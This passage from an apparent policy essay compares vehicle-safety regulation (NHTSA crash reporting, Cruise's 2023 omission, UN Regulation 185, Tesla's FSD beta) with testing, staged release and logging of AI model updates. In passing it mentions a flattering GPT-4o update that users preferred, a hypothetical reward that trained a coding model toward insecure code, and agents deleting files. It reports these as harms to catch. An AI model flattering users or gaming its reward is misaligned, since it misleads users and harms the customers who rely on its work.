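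NHTSA warns that a maker with good telemetry may report more crashes than one with poor telemetry simply because it learns of more of them. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, so a crash may never enter the data if the car sends nothing and the owner doesn't contact the maker. The companies with the worst records may therefore just be the ones that monitor their cars most closely. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that is technically able to receive data from its vehicles, or to monitor them, to identify and report crashes. That would stop companies, at least those with connected cars, from appearing safer by not checking for crashes.

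The same incentive would arise with AI. If a provider's duty to report harmful answers starts only when it finds them, it is safer not to search its logs. Privacy makes this problem harder to solve for AI than for cars. A crash sensor can report that an air bag deployed without recording the passengers' conversation, but the evidence of a harmful answer is usually the user's conversation with the AI.

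Outsiders also see less than NHTSA does, because companies may ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports objects mainly to redacting the written account, since the crash happened on a public road. Hiding the version is at least as serious for software that changes this often, because researchers who don't know which version was involved in a crash can't tell whether an update made the car safer.

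### Cruise's report of October 2023

Ford did not know what had happened. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, knew and left it out.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and, as programmed for such impacts, made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

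Cruise staff spoke to NHTSA by video call the next morning and tried to show the footage. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its own conduct, reported in January 2024 that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing the footage properly. Staff who knew about the dragging didn't mention it and relied on the video to show it. Cruise also omitted the dragging from the written report it had to file within a day and from the update it filed within ten days.

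California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and said it had first learned of the dragging from another government agency. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

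Cruise filed both reports, so a regulator checking only that forms had arrived would have found nothing wrong. The informal call that NHTSA later cited as a reason why one-day reports were unnecessary also took place. An additional deadline wouldn't have helped, because Cruise repeated the omission in its ten-day update. The omission came out because footage existed and agencies talked to each other. The penalties for the false report were small for a company of Cruise's size. The suspension of its permits did far more damage, and a state agency could suspend them because California requires a permit for driverless cars.

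An AI provider usually has even more control over the account of an incident than Cruise did. A crash leaves witnesses, a damaged car and a police report, but if a model helps someone break into a company's network, the conversation showing that it helped may exist only on the provider's servers.

### UN Regulation No. 185

American law mostly applies once there is evidence of a defect, while the United Nations' new rules for automated driving require carmakers to prepare in advance for finding one. The UN rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals, and a "global technical regulation" falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement start a process to bring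 such a text into national law, and must explain in writing if they decide they can't. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not adopt it, but expects it to influence what American regulators regard as good evidence of safety.

No. 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, so reports that it became law in June 2026 are premature. The UN's vehicle standards forum voted for the new rules on 24 June, and in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft text on 30 July. The regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, and it takes effect the day it is adopted.

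According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on how the company manages safety, the argument it makes for its system, and what it observes in service. Whatever car it makes, the company must run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for safety that covers development, production and use. Auditors check this system.

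For each automated feature, the company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that uses claims, reasoning and evidence to show that the feature is free from unreasonable risk. The company might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at night and support this with simulations, track tests and road tests. It would also have to show that its simulator is realistic enough for the simulation results to count as evidence. The claims apply only within the "operational design domain", the conditions the system is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

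Each car must also carry a data recorder that stores safety-related information about the automated system. According to Sidley, the draft includes protections against tampering and requires that the data be retrievable electronically in standard formats, with information from the maker on how to read it. In a case like Cruise's, investigators would have a record other than the company's own description, although they would still need the company's help to interpret it.

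After release, the company has to monitor its vehicles and report what it learns. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) names two classes of reportable occurrence, "critical" and "significant". Consumer Reports (2026) describes three layers of reporting to authorities in the draft global technical regulation: timely notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on both critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The periodic reports might reveal a slow decline that no single event would show. The American crash order isn't designed to detect such declines.

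The company must also use monitoring results to update its safety case. If cars in service keep braking late for cyclists, the company has to revise its list of hazards and can no longer rely on its earlier safety claim. This is probably the most useful idea in the UN rules for a product that changes after release. A safety case for CodeBot could include the claim that it refuses to write malware. If monitoring then found more answers containing malware, the provider would have to correct the model or withdraw the claim.

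The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the US, supports the draft global regulation but considers some of its terms too vague to enforce. One threshold for reporting is an injury that needs "medical attention", which the alliance says could include someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another is a tow-away, although minor damage to a sensor can immobilise an automated car. The alliance would prefer the thresholds in NHTSA's order. It also says that nobody can yet measure whether a system meets the draft's standard of driving as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and that long safety documents could slow software improvements.

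The alliance's strongest criticism is its argument that no country has the technical capacity to assess a safety case in the depth the draft expects. Consumer Reports fears that without independent assessment, a safety case would be a "documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides whether its system is safe. Both could be right, in which case a country that adopts the rules without hiring engineers will mostly collect documents. AI regulators would face the same shortage of engineers, and they would be assessing systems that even the developers understand less well than car engineers understand brakes.

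Guidance on how to apply the rules is still in draft and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In October 2026 the European Commission proposed further amendments, including, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Separate UN and Chinese rules govern the software updates themselves.

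### How far the comparison with AI holds

Every car has an identification number and, normally, a registered owner, so a maker knows how many of its cars have a defect and where to send recall letters. An AI provider that hosts its model on its own servers has an advantage over car makers, because it can change the model for everybody at once without waiting for owners to act. But a provider that has published its model's weights for anyone to download may not know who has a copy. Other companies also build new products from those copies, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. NHTSA treats an automated driving system as vehicle equipment, so the system's developer has safety duties even if another company built the car. An AI law could similarly require the original developer to notify the companies that build on its model, though the developer could notify only the companies it knows about.

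Car use can also be measured in miles driven. A hundred crashes are alarming in a fleet that has driven a million miles and much less so in one that has driven a billion. Yet the main federal crash database, which is built from reports under NHTSA's order, doesn't include mileage or even fleet size, and NHTSA warns that its crash counts can't be used to compare companies fairly. Consumer Reports wants the agency to require mileage, along with details such as whether the car was outside its intended conditions and whether a remote operator was involved.

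Even with the mileage, rare harms take a long time to measure. If a system causes R deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−Rn). That chance falls to 5% at about 3/R miles, so the system must drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below R. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. If an update substantially changes how the fleet drives, the earlier miles may no longer count as evidence.

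Popular AI products accumulate use much faster than cars do. To show that a coding model makes a dangerous suggestion less than once in a million requests, a provider would need about three million requests without one. Cursor's Tab model, at 400 million requests a day, handles that many in about 11 minutes, so even a five-hour release cycle leaves plenty of time to collect enough requests. But somebody has to recognise a dangerous suggestion, and no one can read three million suggestions in 11 minutes. An automatic checker can process that many, but it will miss faults that its designers didn't think of.

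Requests are also a poor measure of exposure to danger. Driving a mile on a wet city street is riskier than driving a mile on an empty motorway, but the activity is the same. Requests can be for anything from a cake recipe to help with a virus, and an agent may spend several hours on one. A harm rate per million requests would fall if the product attracted more people who wanted recipes, even if it had become more dangerous to everyone else. Providers could report separate rates for narrower uses, such as medical questions or commands run on a customer's computer. That would work best for a company using the model for one job, such as a hospital's appointment assistant, which can have something like an operational design domain. General chatbots are marketed as having no such limits.

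Cars and AI systems differ most in how people learn of the harm. A serious crash brings police and an ambulance, and the injured person knows that a car was involved. Someone whose personal details leak through insecure code written by Composer has no reason to suspect Composer. An insurance customer who pays more because a model has learned to discriminate sees only the price. Neither will file the kind of complaint that NHTSA's investigators rely on, and each harm may be too small to investigate on its own. Reporting rules modelled on NHTSA's order would suit AI harms that people notice at once, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. For diffuse harms, the periodic reports in the UN rules are the better model, provided the company measures the right things.

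### Harm before anyone buys the product

The research group AI Impacts raised a more basic objection in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). Product-safety rules assume that a company can develop and test a product without endangering the public, so checks at or after release come soon enough. That may be false for advanced AI. A sufficiently capable system could do serious harm during training, testing or internal use, and a thief could steal its weights before release. In those cases, a recall law that applies only after a sale would come too late.

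Car regulation now starts before a car is sold. NHTSA's order covers prototypes and developers' test fleets if they use public roads, because a pedestrian is in the same danger whether or not anyone has bought the car. The UN's safety management system starts even earlier, at design and development, and auditors can examine it before the first car leaves the factory. If AI duties also began when the public was first exposed to risk, a provider's duties would start when its model first gains access to the internet or its staff first rely on the model for real work. Audits of how the provider trains and secures its models would have to begin earlier.

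This answers the complaint about timing but not the one about scale. NHTSA looks for patterns, and the court in the General Motors case asked for a significant number of failures. Such a system finds defects only after people have been hurt, which is tolerable when each failure injures a few people and a recall can prevent most later injuries. If a single failure could be catastrophic, or if a model's weights have already been stolen, a recall may come too late to prevent the harm. A regulator would then need the power to stop a system before it fails, as European authorities can when they refuse to approve a car.

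## Testing an update on some users before releasing it to all

A beta test is meant to catch faults before most people have the product, whereas a recall repairs a product that its buyers already own. Volunteers use an unfinished version and tell the developers what goes wrong. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) report in *Safe Velocity* that almost all software now has a beta testing scheme, and that Microsoft's for Windows had over a million members. They doubt that any company could find every fault in a laboratory, because there are too many combinations of devices, networks and connected services, and because some AI learns from its users.

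### Stages, comparisons and switches

In a staged release, the company gives the update to a small share of users and extends it to more only if the results are good. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this canarying, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. It gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If 5% of requests go to that version, 1% of all requests fail. An engineer who watches only the overall error rate may mistake that 1% for ordinary noise, so the monitoring software has to record which version handled each request.

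Microsoft's Office team used four stages:

| Stage | Who gets the new version | Usual time | What the results must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood | Up to several hundred developers and staff volunteers | Days to a week | People use the feature, and no key measure, such as the crash rate, worsens by more than about 10% |
| Internal | Hundreds to thousands of employees | Up to a week | The same limit on key measures, and no fall in use |
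| Insiders | Tens to hundreds of thousands of outside volunteers | 2–4 weeks | A direct benefit, and no harm to other measures |
| Production | Hundreds of thousands to millions of ordinary users | 2–4 weeks or longer | An improvement in the main measures of success |

A feature that passes every stage on the first try takes roughly one to two and a half months, which is far too slow for a release cycle like Cursor's.

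Microsoft ran an A/B test within each stage. In an A/B test, software assigns users to the old or new version at random, so outside influences affect both groups equally and the test can detect changes of less than 1%. A company that only compares its figures before and after an update may mistake a difference between weekdays and weekends for an effect of the update. Xia and colleagues say this method reliably detects only changes of about 10% or more.

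A 2017 A/B test of Word on Android phones showed why Microsoft did not rely on volunteers' comments. The new version opened documents in a view that was easier to edit, and most of the volunteers who commented said they liked it. In the test, people who edited or created documents used Word more, but the roughly 70% who only read documents used it less. Users also switched out of the new view within five seconds 13% more often than out of the old one. Microsoft redesigned the feature. An AI provider that relied on enthusiastic testers could similarly misjudge how an update would affect most of its users.

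Companies can also install new code without letting anyone use it. O'Reilly's *Deployment and Release* distinguishes deploying software, which puts it on the machines, from releasing a feature to users. Engineers can deploy a feature switched off, turn it on for a random group of users, and turn it off again if it causes problems. An AI provider could do this with a new tool or filter. It could also switch users between two checkpoints, but it normally couldn't switch off a single behavior that the newer checkpoint had learned in training. A training run that adjusts all of a model's weights also doesn't fit Google's advice to keep changes small and self-contained so that they are easy to undo.

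In shadow running, software copies live requests to the new version and discards its output, so users see only the old version's answers. Google warns that the new version can still interfere with the old one if the two share stored data. With a chatbot, comparing the two versions is reliable for only one answer at a time, because the user's next message responds to the old version's answer. With an agent, the provider has to block or simulate the new version's actions, or a customer's email might go out twice.

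A company can use software to stop a release automatically. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that automatically compares key measures during a change, after which the release can continue, be reversed or wait for a person to decide. Microsoft's teams could have a release shut down automatically if a key measure became drastically worse. If the threshold is too strict, the software stops good updates and engineers learn to ignore it, but if it is too loose, bad updates get through. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a pass mark before each stage of an AI project but treating it as provisional, since only real use shows whether the application is worth having.

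These methods work best for faults that software can count, such as crashes and slow responses. If a chatbot gives false medical advice quickly and fluently, the monitoring software records the request as successful. Users may even prefer the worse version, as they seemed to in A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### Why a developer would release a harmful algorithm after testing it

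Even a perfect test wouldn't help if the company ignored the result. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) uses an economic model to examine when a company would ignore a test result. The beta test in their model measures harm to society, whereas most companies test whether customers like the product.

In the model, one developer chooses its algorithm's novelty, ℓ, where ℓ = 0 means no change from existing technology. Of N households, μ buy the algorithm. It is worth u(ℓ) × μ to each buyer, so it becomes more useful as more people have it. It may also harm everybody, including people who didn't buy it. Each household loses φ(ℓ)² × μ², and so does the developer. Nobody knows φ(ℓ) in advance. Its expected square, σ²(ℓ), measures this uncertainty and grows with novelty.

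Suppose a test has revealed φ. The developer has no competitors, so it charges each buyer the full value of the algorithm, uμ, and earns uμ² in total. From this it subtracts only the harm it suffers itself:

developer's gain = uμ² − φ²μ² = (u − φ²)μ²

This is positive or zero when φ² ≤ u, so the developer releases the algorithm. Society has to count the harm to all N households as well as to the developer. The price makes no difference to this total, because it only moves money from the households to the developer:

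society's gain = uμ² − (N + 1)φ²μ² = [u − (N + 1)φ²]μ²

Society therefore gains only when φ² ≤ u/(N + 1). Between the two limits, the developer profits from an algorithm that makes society as a whole worse off.

For example, let N = 99, u = 1 and φ² = 0.05. Here φ² is below the developer's limit of 1 but above society's limit of 0.01, so the developer releases the algorithm and society would withdraw it. If all 99 households buy it, μ² is 9,801. The developer receives 9,801 in sales and suffers about 490 in harm, so it gains about 9,311 overall. Each household pays exactly what the algorithm is worth to it and also suffers about 490 in harm, so the households together lose about 48,515. The combined loss for the developer and households is 39,204. The households still buy because almost all the harm to each one comes from other people's use, so refusing to buy would barely reduce it.

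The developer is also too reluctant to test. It releases the algorithm to everyone at once if the expected harm to the developer, σ², is no more than u. Society would want a test whenever σ² is above u/(N + 1). In the example, the developer would skip a test that society wanted for any σ² between 0.01 and 1.

The factor of N + 1 comes from assuming that the developer suffers as much as one household. A real company could also lose its reputation and customers or be sued, so the gap should usually be smaller. In another version of the model, the algorithm harms its own users by manipulating them into acting against their interests. The developer isn't affected, so it never tests for harm or withdraws the product.

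### Approval, liability and compulsory testing

Regulators could simply approve or refuse each release. In the 2023 model, this prevents harmful releases, but the developer still chooses an algorithm that is too novel. For any algorithm the regulator approves, the developer gets all the benefit and bears only 1/(N + 1) of the harm, so it takes bigger risks at the design stage than is best for society.

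A second possibility is to make the developer pay for all the harm to households. The developer's gain then equals society's, so it makes the right decisions about novelty, testing and release without needing anyone's permission. However, a company can't pay more than it has, so the model limits the payment to the developer's revenue.

When damages are limited to the developer's revenue, liability still leads it to withdraw a harmful algorithm after a test. In the example, damages for the harm to households would be about 48,515, far more than the 9,801 in sales. The developer would lose all its revenue and still suffer its own share of the harm, so it withdraws the algorithm. But the limit weakens its reason to test. Suppose there is a 99% chance that φ² is 0 and a 1% chance that it is 10. The expected harm to society, in the same units as u, is 100 × 0.1 = 10, ten times the benefit. The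 developer expects to suffer 0.1 of that harm itself and to pay 0.01 in damages, because it never pays more than its revenue. It therefore releases the algorithm to everyone without a test.

In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues proposed combining limited liability with a compulsory test. The developer must learn the algorithm's harm while few people are using it, and liability gives the developer a reason to act on the result. This combination gives the best outcome whenever a test is worth having, but it also delays algorithms so similar to existing ones that society would be better off releasing them immediately. Compulsory testing without liability fails because the developer would still release anything with φ² ≤ u.

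A good test can also justify releasing more novel algorithms. In one numerical example, the best novelty level for society is 0.16 if the algorithm must be released to everyone at once, and 10.7 if it can be tested first. The unregulated developer chooses 0.6. These figures have no real-world units, but the example shows that a regulator who only limits novelty could prevent valuable experiments.

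The same economists reached a different conclusion in a 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which now assumes that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. An optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages, so even unlimited liability doesn't make it careful enough. A tax based on expected harm would have to correct for this optimism, but regulators can't observe it, and a developer could pay less by pretending to be more worried than it is. In this version, the best policy is for the regulator to set the size of the test and then approve or refuse the wider release. The economists compare this to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with a limited number of customers. The British financial regulator introduced sandboxes in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them.

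Approval does better in the 2026 model partly because the model starts after the developer has designed the algorithm. It therefore leaves out the earlier objection that approval lets developers choose projects that are too risky. The model also measures society's welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator has misjudged the risk, compulsory tests and refusals could keep out useful updates. The case for approval is therefore good where developers have a record of underestimating harm, but weaker where regulators know much less than developers.

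Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, conclude that liability is useful for discouraging excessive experiments when an activity brings few benefits to outsiders, but that it can discourage valuable activities when those benefits are large. They also favour lenient approval rules wherever a regulator uses approval.

All this assumes that the results of a test become public. A developer that runs its own test can choose how thoroughly to look for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can spend resources either on developing its product or on investigating the harm it might do. The regulator can fine the company only with proof of harm, but can sometimes ban a product without proof. The company gains nothing by investigating, whether the expected harm is modest or large. If it is modest, the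 regulator allows a product whose harm is unproven, so an investigation can only bring the company a fine. If it is large, the company could avoid a ban by proving the amount of harm, but the efficient fine would then take all its profit.

Their results are mainly about products that can't easily be changed, such as asbestos and lead paint. An AI developer that finds a fault during a test can often patch it before the wider release and avoid most of the damages, so it has more reason to look for faults. The law could strengthen that reason by being more lenient about faults the developer found, reported and repaired during a test than about faults it released to everybody.

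Some companies limit releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group under the name Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this as exactly the kind of test in their model, and recall that people thought such a test implausible when they first presented the paper. This is only one example, though. The model predicts that developers will test voluntarily when they expect the harm to themselves to be large, so voluntary testing is harder to rely on for updates whose risks fall mainly on other people.

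### What a small test can't show

The 2023 model relies on the assumption that a test on a tiny fraction of households reveals φ perfectly. But the harm in the model grows with the square of the number of users. If one household out of 99 tries the algorithm in the example, each household suffers a harm of 0.05, compared with 490 after a full release. Testers would therefore have to measure an effect about 10,000 times smaller than that of a full release.

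A test on a small group of users can find a mistake in an update, but it can't show what happens when the mistake reaches everyone. A program that writes persuasive political messages may do no detectable damage with 100 users and a great deal with 100 million. If a coding model repeats the same security mistake, it creates a few vulnerable programs during a test, but after a full release thousands of companies may have the same weakness, and one attacker could exploit them all.

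A footnote in the 2023 paper mentions that the information from a test could depend on the number of testers, and the 2026 version adopts this. If μ₁ people take part, the chance that the test produces any information is (μ₁/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed to make this certain and α is less than 1. With κ = 10,000 and α = ½, a test on 100 people has a 10% chance of being informative, and one on 2,500 has a 50% chance. Some uncertainty remains even after an informative test, and short-term effects can differ from long-term ones. This is more realistic, but the formula still treats a test as either informative or not, whereas in practice the same test can reveal a common fault and miss a rare one.

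In both versions the algorithm also stays the same after the test. The 2023 paper presents compulsory testing as nearly ideal because a test normally takes a small part of the time an algorithm is in use. If a company replaces its model every five hours, a one-hour test takes a fifth of that time, and the result is of limited use for the next version. With a model like CodeBot, the test itself could change φ.

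Henry and colleagues' model is closer to what an AI provider does, because learning continues after the release and the company or regulator withdraws the activity if enough bad news accumulates. But in their model the activity doesn't change while the evidence accumulates. A provider that keeps changing its AI model has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies, and no general rule can settle that. Most of it still applies after a change to the wording of a greeting, but it may not after a new round of reinforcement learning.

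### How long it takes to see a rare harm

RAND's calculation for deaths per mile also applies to conversations. If each conversation has the same small, independent risk p of a harm, a tester needs about 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Take a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, and a provider that sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to the new version:

| How often the harm occurs | Conversations needed | Time with 1% of traffic | Time with all traffic |
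|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7.2 hours | 4.3 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 7.2 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 3 days |

A staged release is a good way to find common faults. It can expose a 1-in-10,000 harm within a working day, but it would take 300 days to find a 1-in-10-million harm, which would happen about once a day after a full release. The provider can reasonably release the update and watch for the rarer harm if each case is an embarrassing answer. If each case helps someone make a weapon, the provider needs to test for that behaviour directly before release.

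A provider that replaces its model every five hours collects even less evidence about each version. At 100,000 conversations a day, the new version handles about 20,800 in that time, enough to reveal only harms more common than about 1 in 7,000. Raising its share of traffic from 1% to 10% would reveal harms as rare as about 1 in 70,000, but would also expose ten times as many people to any fault. Google says the same constraint applies to ordinary software, where a company that releases 20 times a day has to keep its trials much shorter than one that releases weekly. It also strongly advises against running several trials at once, because their effects can become mixed up.

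If the same fault persists through many versions, the provider can combine evidence from all of them. Sixty consecutive five-hour versions would give it 12.5 days of trial data. This helps with an old fault, but not with a harm that the latest update introduced.

These times are also optimistic, because an automatic checker that catches only half the cases would need twice as many conversations. Seeing one case doesn't prove that the update caused it, since the old version might do the same thing just as often. The provider has to compare the two versions' rates. Xia and colleagues give a standard rule for an A/B test, in which the number of users in each group is 16 times the variance of the measure, divided by the square of the change to be detected. By this rule, detecting a 10% rise in a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations takes about 16 million conversations in each group,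 or 160 days at 100,000 a day.

The risk also varies between conversations. Most users will never ask for malware, but one attacker may ask a thousand times. If the provider tests the update on a random 1% of its users, any particular attacker has a 99% chance of being left out, however many messages that person sends. The trial may then reveal no problems even though harm would be frequent after release. A provider can partly make up for this by hiring people to attack the new version during the trial.

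### Tesla's "beta" and the people outside the car

People who join a beta test know that the software may fail, but users in an A/B test often don't know that they have the new version. Consent is even harder to get when the software can hurt people who aren't using it, as with Tesla's driver assistance.

Tesla called Autopilot a beta when it released the system to its customers in 2015. Roy (2016) defended the label as honest in *It's Not Just Tesla Autopilot—Everything Is in Beta*. He argued that the idea of a "final release" is misleading because all cars have defects and all manufacturers revise their software. He also argued that driving software could never be ready without large-scale use on real roads, and that a car that received continual updates would always be the safest version of itself.

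Car software is never finished, as Roy said, and an update can make a car less safe. In October 2020, Tesla began giving a small group of owners a more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving Beta, which drivers still had to supervise. A year later it released version 10.3, which caused false collision warnings and sudden braking in some cars. Tesla withdrew the update within about a day and then recalled nearly 12,000 cars. Because the release was staged, most Teslas never received the faulty version. The recall also showed that calling software "beta" doesn't exempt a company from its duty to report and correct a safety defect.

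In 2021 Tesla admitted owners who had asked to take part and whose driving its software scored highly enough, so the testers were probably more careful than the average driver and quicker to correct the car. This was a sensible way to reduce the danger, but it made the trial less informative about how the system would perform with other drivers. Some early testers also had to sign confidentiality agreements, which NHTSA questioned in October 2021 because it relies on owners to report defects.

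Other people on the road have not agreed to test an update, but its faults can endanger them, as when a car brakes for no reason in front of another driver. In April 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot on drove through the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for his phone. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. By then, more than six years after the crash, Tesla had replaced the software many times. Liability this delayed can do little to prevent faults in the next update.

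Benavides Leon suffered what Guerreiro and colleagues call an external harm. A buyer who understands a product's risks can refuse to buy it, but a bystander has no such choice. Many tests of AI systems have the same problem. A hospital can agree to try a new version of an appointment assistant, but its patients suffer if the assistant loses their bookings. A programmer can accept the risk that an experimental agent will delete files, but not on behalf of the customers whose records are in those files.

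A provider can't ask every bystander for permission, so it has to limit the harm a test could do to them. It can begin with shadow running, block actions that can't be undone, and keep the agent away from other people's data until it has passed. It can also pay promptly for any damage, without making the victim prove which version caused it. If a test could still seriously injure people who have no say in it, someone other than the developer should decide whether it goes ahead. China has gone further with driver assistance and banned public beta tests.

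## Recording what the system did and which version did it

Someone harmed by an AI system rarely knows which version was responsible, and the provider may not know either. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

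On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", according to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026). The third change added restrictions to the system prompt.

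Each change reached a different share of users on its own schedule, so people described very different symptoms, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public. A log containing only the model's name would have shown none of these changes.

### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent part of 2025 asking people who monitor AI systems what makes the work difficult. It held workshops for 33 federal staff, 26 outside specialists and 157 people from its AI Consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They divide monitoring into six categories:

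- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service runs consistently
- human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether they can understand it
- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: laws, standards and the provider's own rules
- large-scale impacts: wider effects on people and society

All six depend on good records, and three of the problems that practitioners raised concern records. An AI service runs on many machines and components, each with its own log, and combining the logs is difficult. Companies also share little information along the supply chain, so a developer may not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and reports it. Logs can also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

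NIST AI 800-4 lists reported problems without measuring how common each one is. NIST staff took notes at the workshops instead of recording them. The finding on scattered logs rests on a brief workshop comment and a few papers. Operations and compliance received less attention than the other categories. Participants repeatedly asked for standards, but the document doesn't specify what a log should contain.

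### A minimum record of one interaction

An investigator needs at least these nine fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity and time | A unique number for the interaction, a code for the account, and the start and end times |
| Weights | The exact checkpoint, and any adapter added to it |
| Instructions and settings | The versions of the system prompt and of settings such as the amount of reasoning |
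| Filters and routing | The versions of the filters, what they blocked, and which model and machines produced the answer |
| Tools | The version of each tool, or what it returned if another company controls it |
| Memory | The saved notes, documents and earlier reasoning the model received, and anything the software removed |
| Inputs and outputs | The full text or a protected summary |
| Actions | Each command or tool call, its result, and any human approval |
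| Outcome | Whether the user kept the result, complained or suffered harm, added later if necessary |

A product name such as "gpt-5" is too vague to identify the weights. A provider can instead identify them with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole weights file that changes if even one weight changes. The provider can also hash its prompts and filters, list all the hashes in a numbered manifest, and put only the manifest's number in each interaction record. If it sends customers that number with every answer, they can quote it when they complain.

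The record of each interaction needs a version number because the time alone may not identify the version. During a staged release or an A/B test, two people may use different versions at the same moment, and customers who run the software on their own machines may update it weeks late.

Continual learning would make versions harder to record. Saving every version is practical if the training changes only a small adapter, as in CLaaS. If the training changes all the weights of a large model and the provider saves only hourly checkpoints, the provider can't exactly reproduce an answer the model gave between checkpoints.

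### A record of each update

The provider also needs a record of each change to the system. For new weights, the record should identify the previous checkpoint, the data used in training, any data left out, and the version of the code that calculated the reward. It should include every test result, even the failures. It should also name the person who approved the release, and show when each group of users received the new version and which version engineers would restore if it went wrong.

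Changes to prompts, filters and settings need the same treatment, as the Claude Code faults showed. InfoQ reported that Anthropic afterwards promised to version its system-prompt changes more carefully. Recording who released a change also matters when a company blames unauthorised edits, as xAI did with Grok.

These records are less useful if the people they might embarrass can rewrite them. In its guide to record-keeping, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests putting someone from outside the development team in charge of capturing records, and recommends logging who has looked at them. The data recorders in the UN's rules for automated cars serve the same purpose.

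### Tracing one complaint

Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, writes an online shop's login page in June, and the code stores customers' passwords unencrypted. In September, thieves steal the passwords, and the shop complains to CodeBot's provider.

The provider first has to find the interaction. If CodeBot attached the interaction number to the code, the provider can go straight to the right record. Otherwise, it has to search by account and date, and a programmer may have used CodeBot hundreds of times that day.

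The record shows which version of each component produced the code. Engineers restore that configuration and send the original request 100 times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If 30 of the answers store passwords unencrypted, compared with two from the previous checkpoint, the update is the likely cause. The engineers can't run this test without the text of the request.

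A missing memory field could lead the engineers to the wrong conclusion. CodeBot might have had a saved note that the shop's website was only a demonstration and didn't need security. If the engineers reran CodeBot without that note, the fault might not reappear and they might dismiss the complaint. If they knew about the note, they could correct it without changing the weights.

If the previous checkpoint has the same fault, the engineers can test a version halfway through the history, then one halfway through the remaining half, and so on. This search takes about ten rounds for 1,000 versions, provided the fault has been present ever since it first appeared and the provider has kept the old checkpoints.

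The engineers can then use the update record to find the training batch. They might learn that the reward favoured code that users kept for an hour, and that the batch contained 400 examples of kept code with unencrypted passwords. Without the reward definition, they could find the bad examples but not explain why training had encouraged them. They would also need the interaction numbers in the batch to warn the customers who had received that code.

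Even this doesn't prove that the 400 examples caused the fault, because training combines the effects of many examples in the same weights. The engineers could test the explanation by going back to the earlier checkpoint and repeating the training without those examples. If the provider has deleted the batch, they can't run this test, though they can still restore the earlier checkpoint.

### Full logs, samples and summaries made on the device

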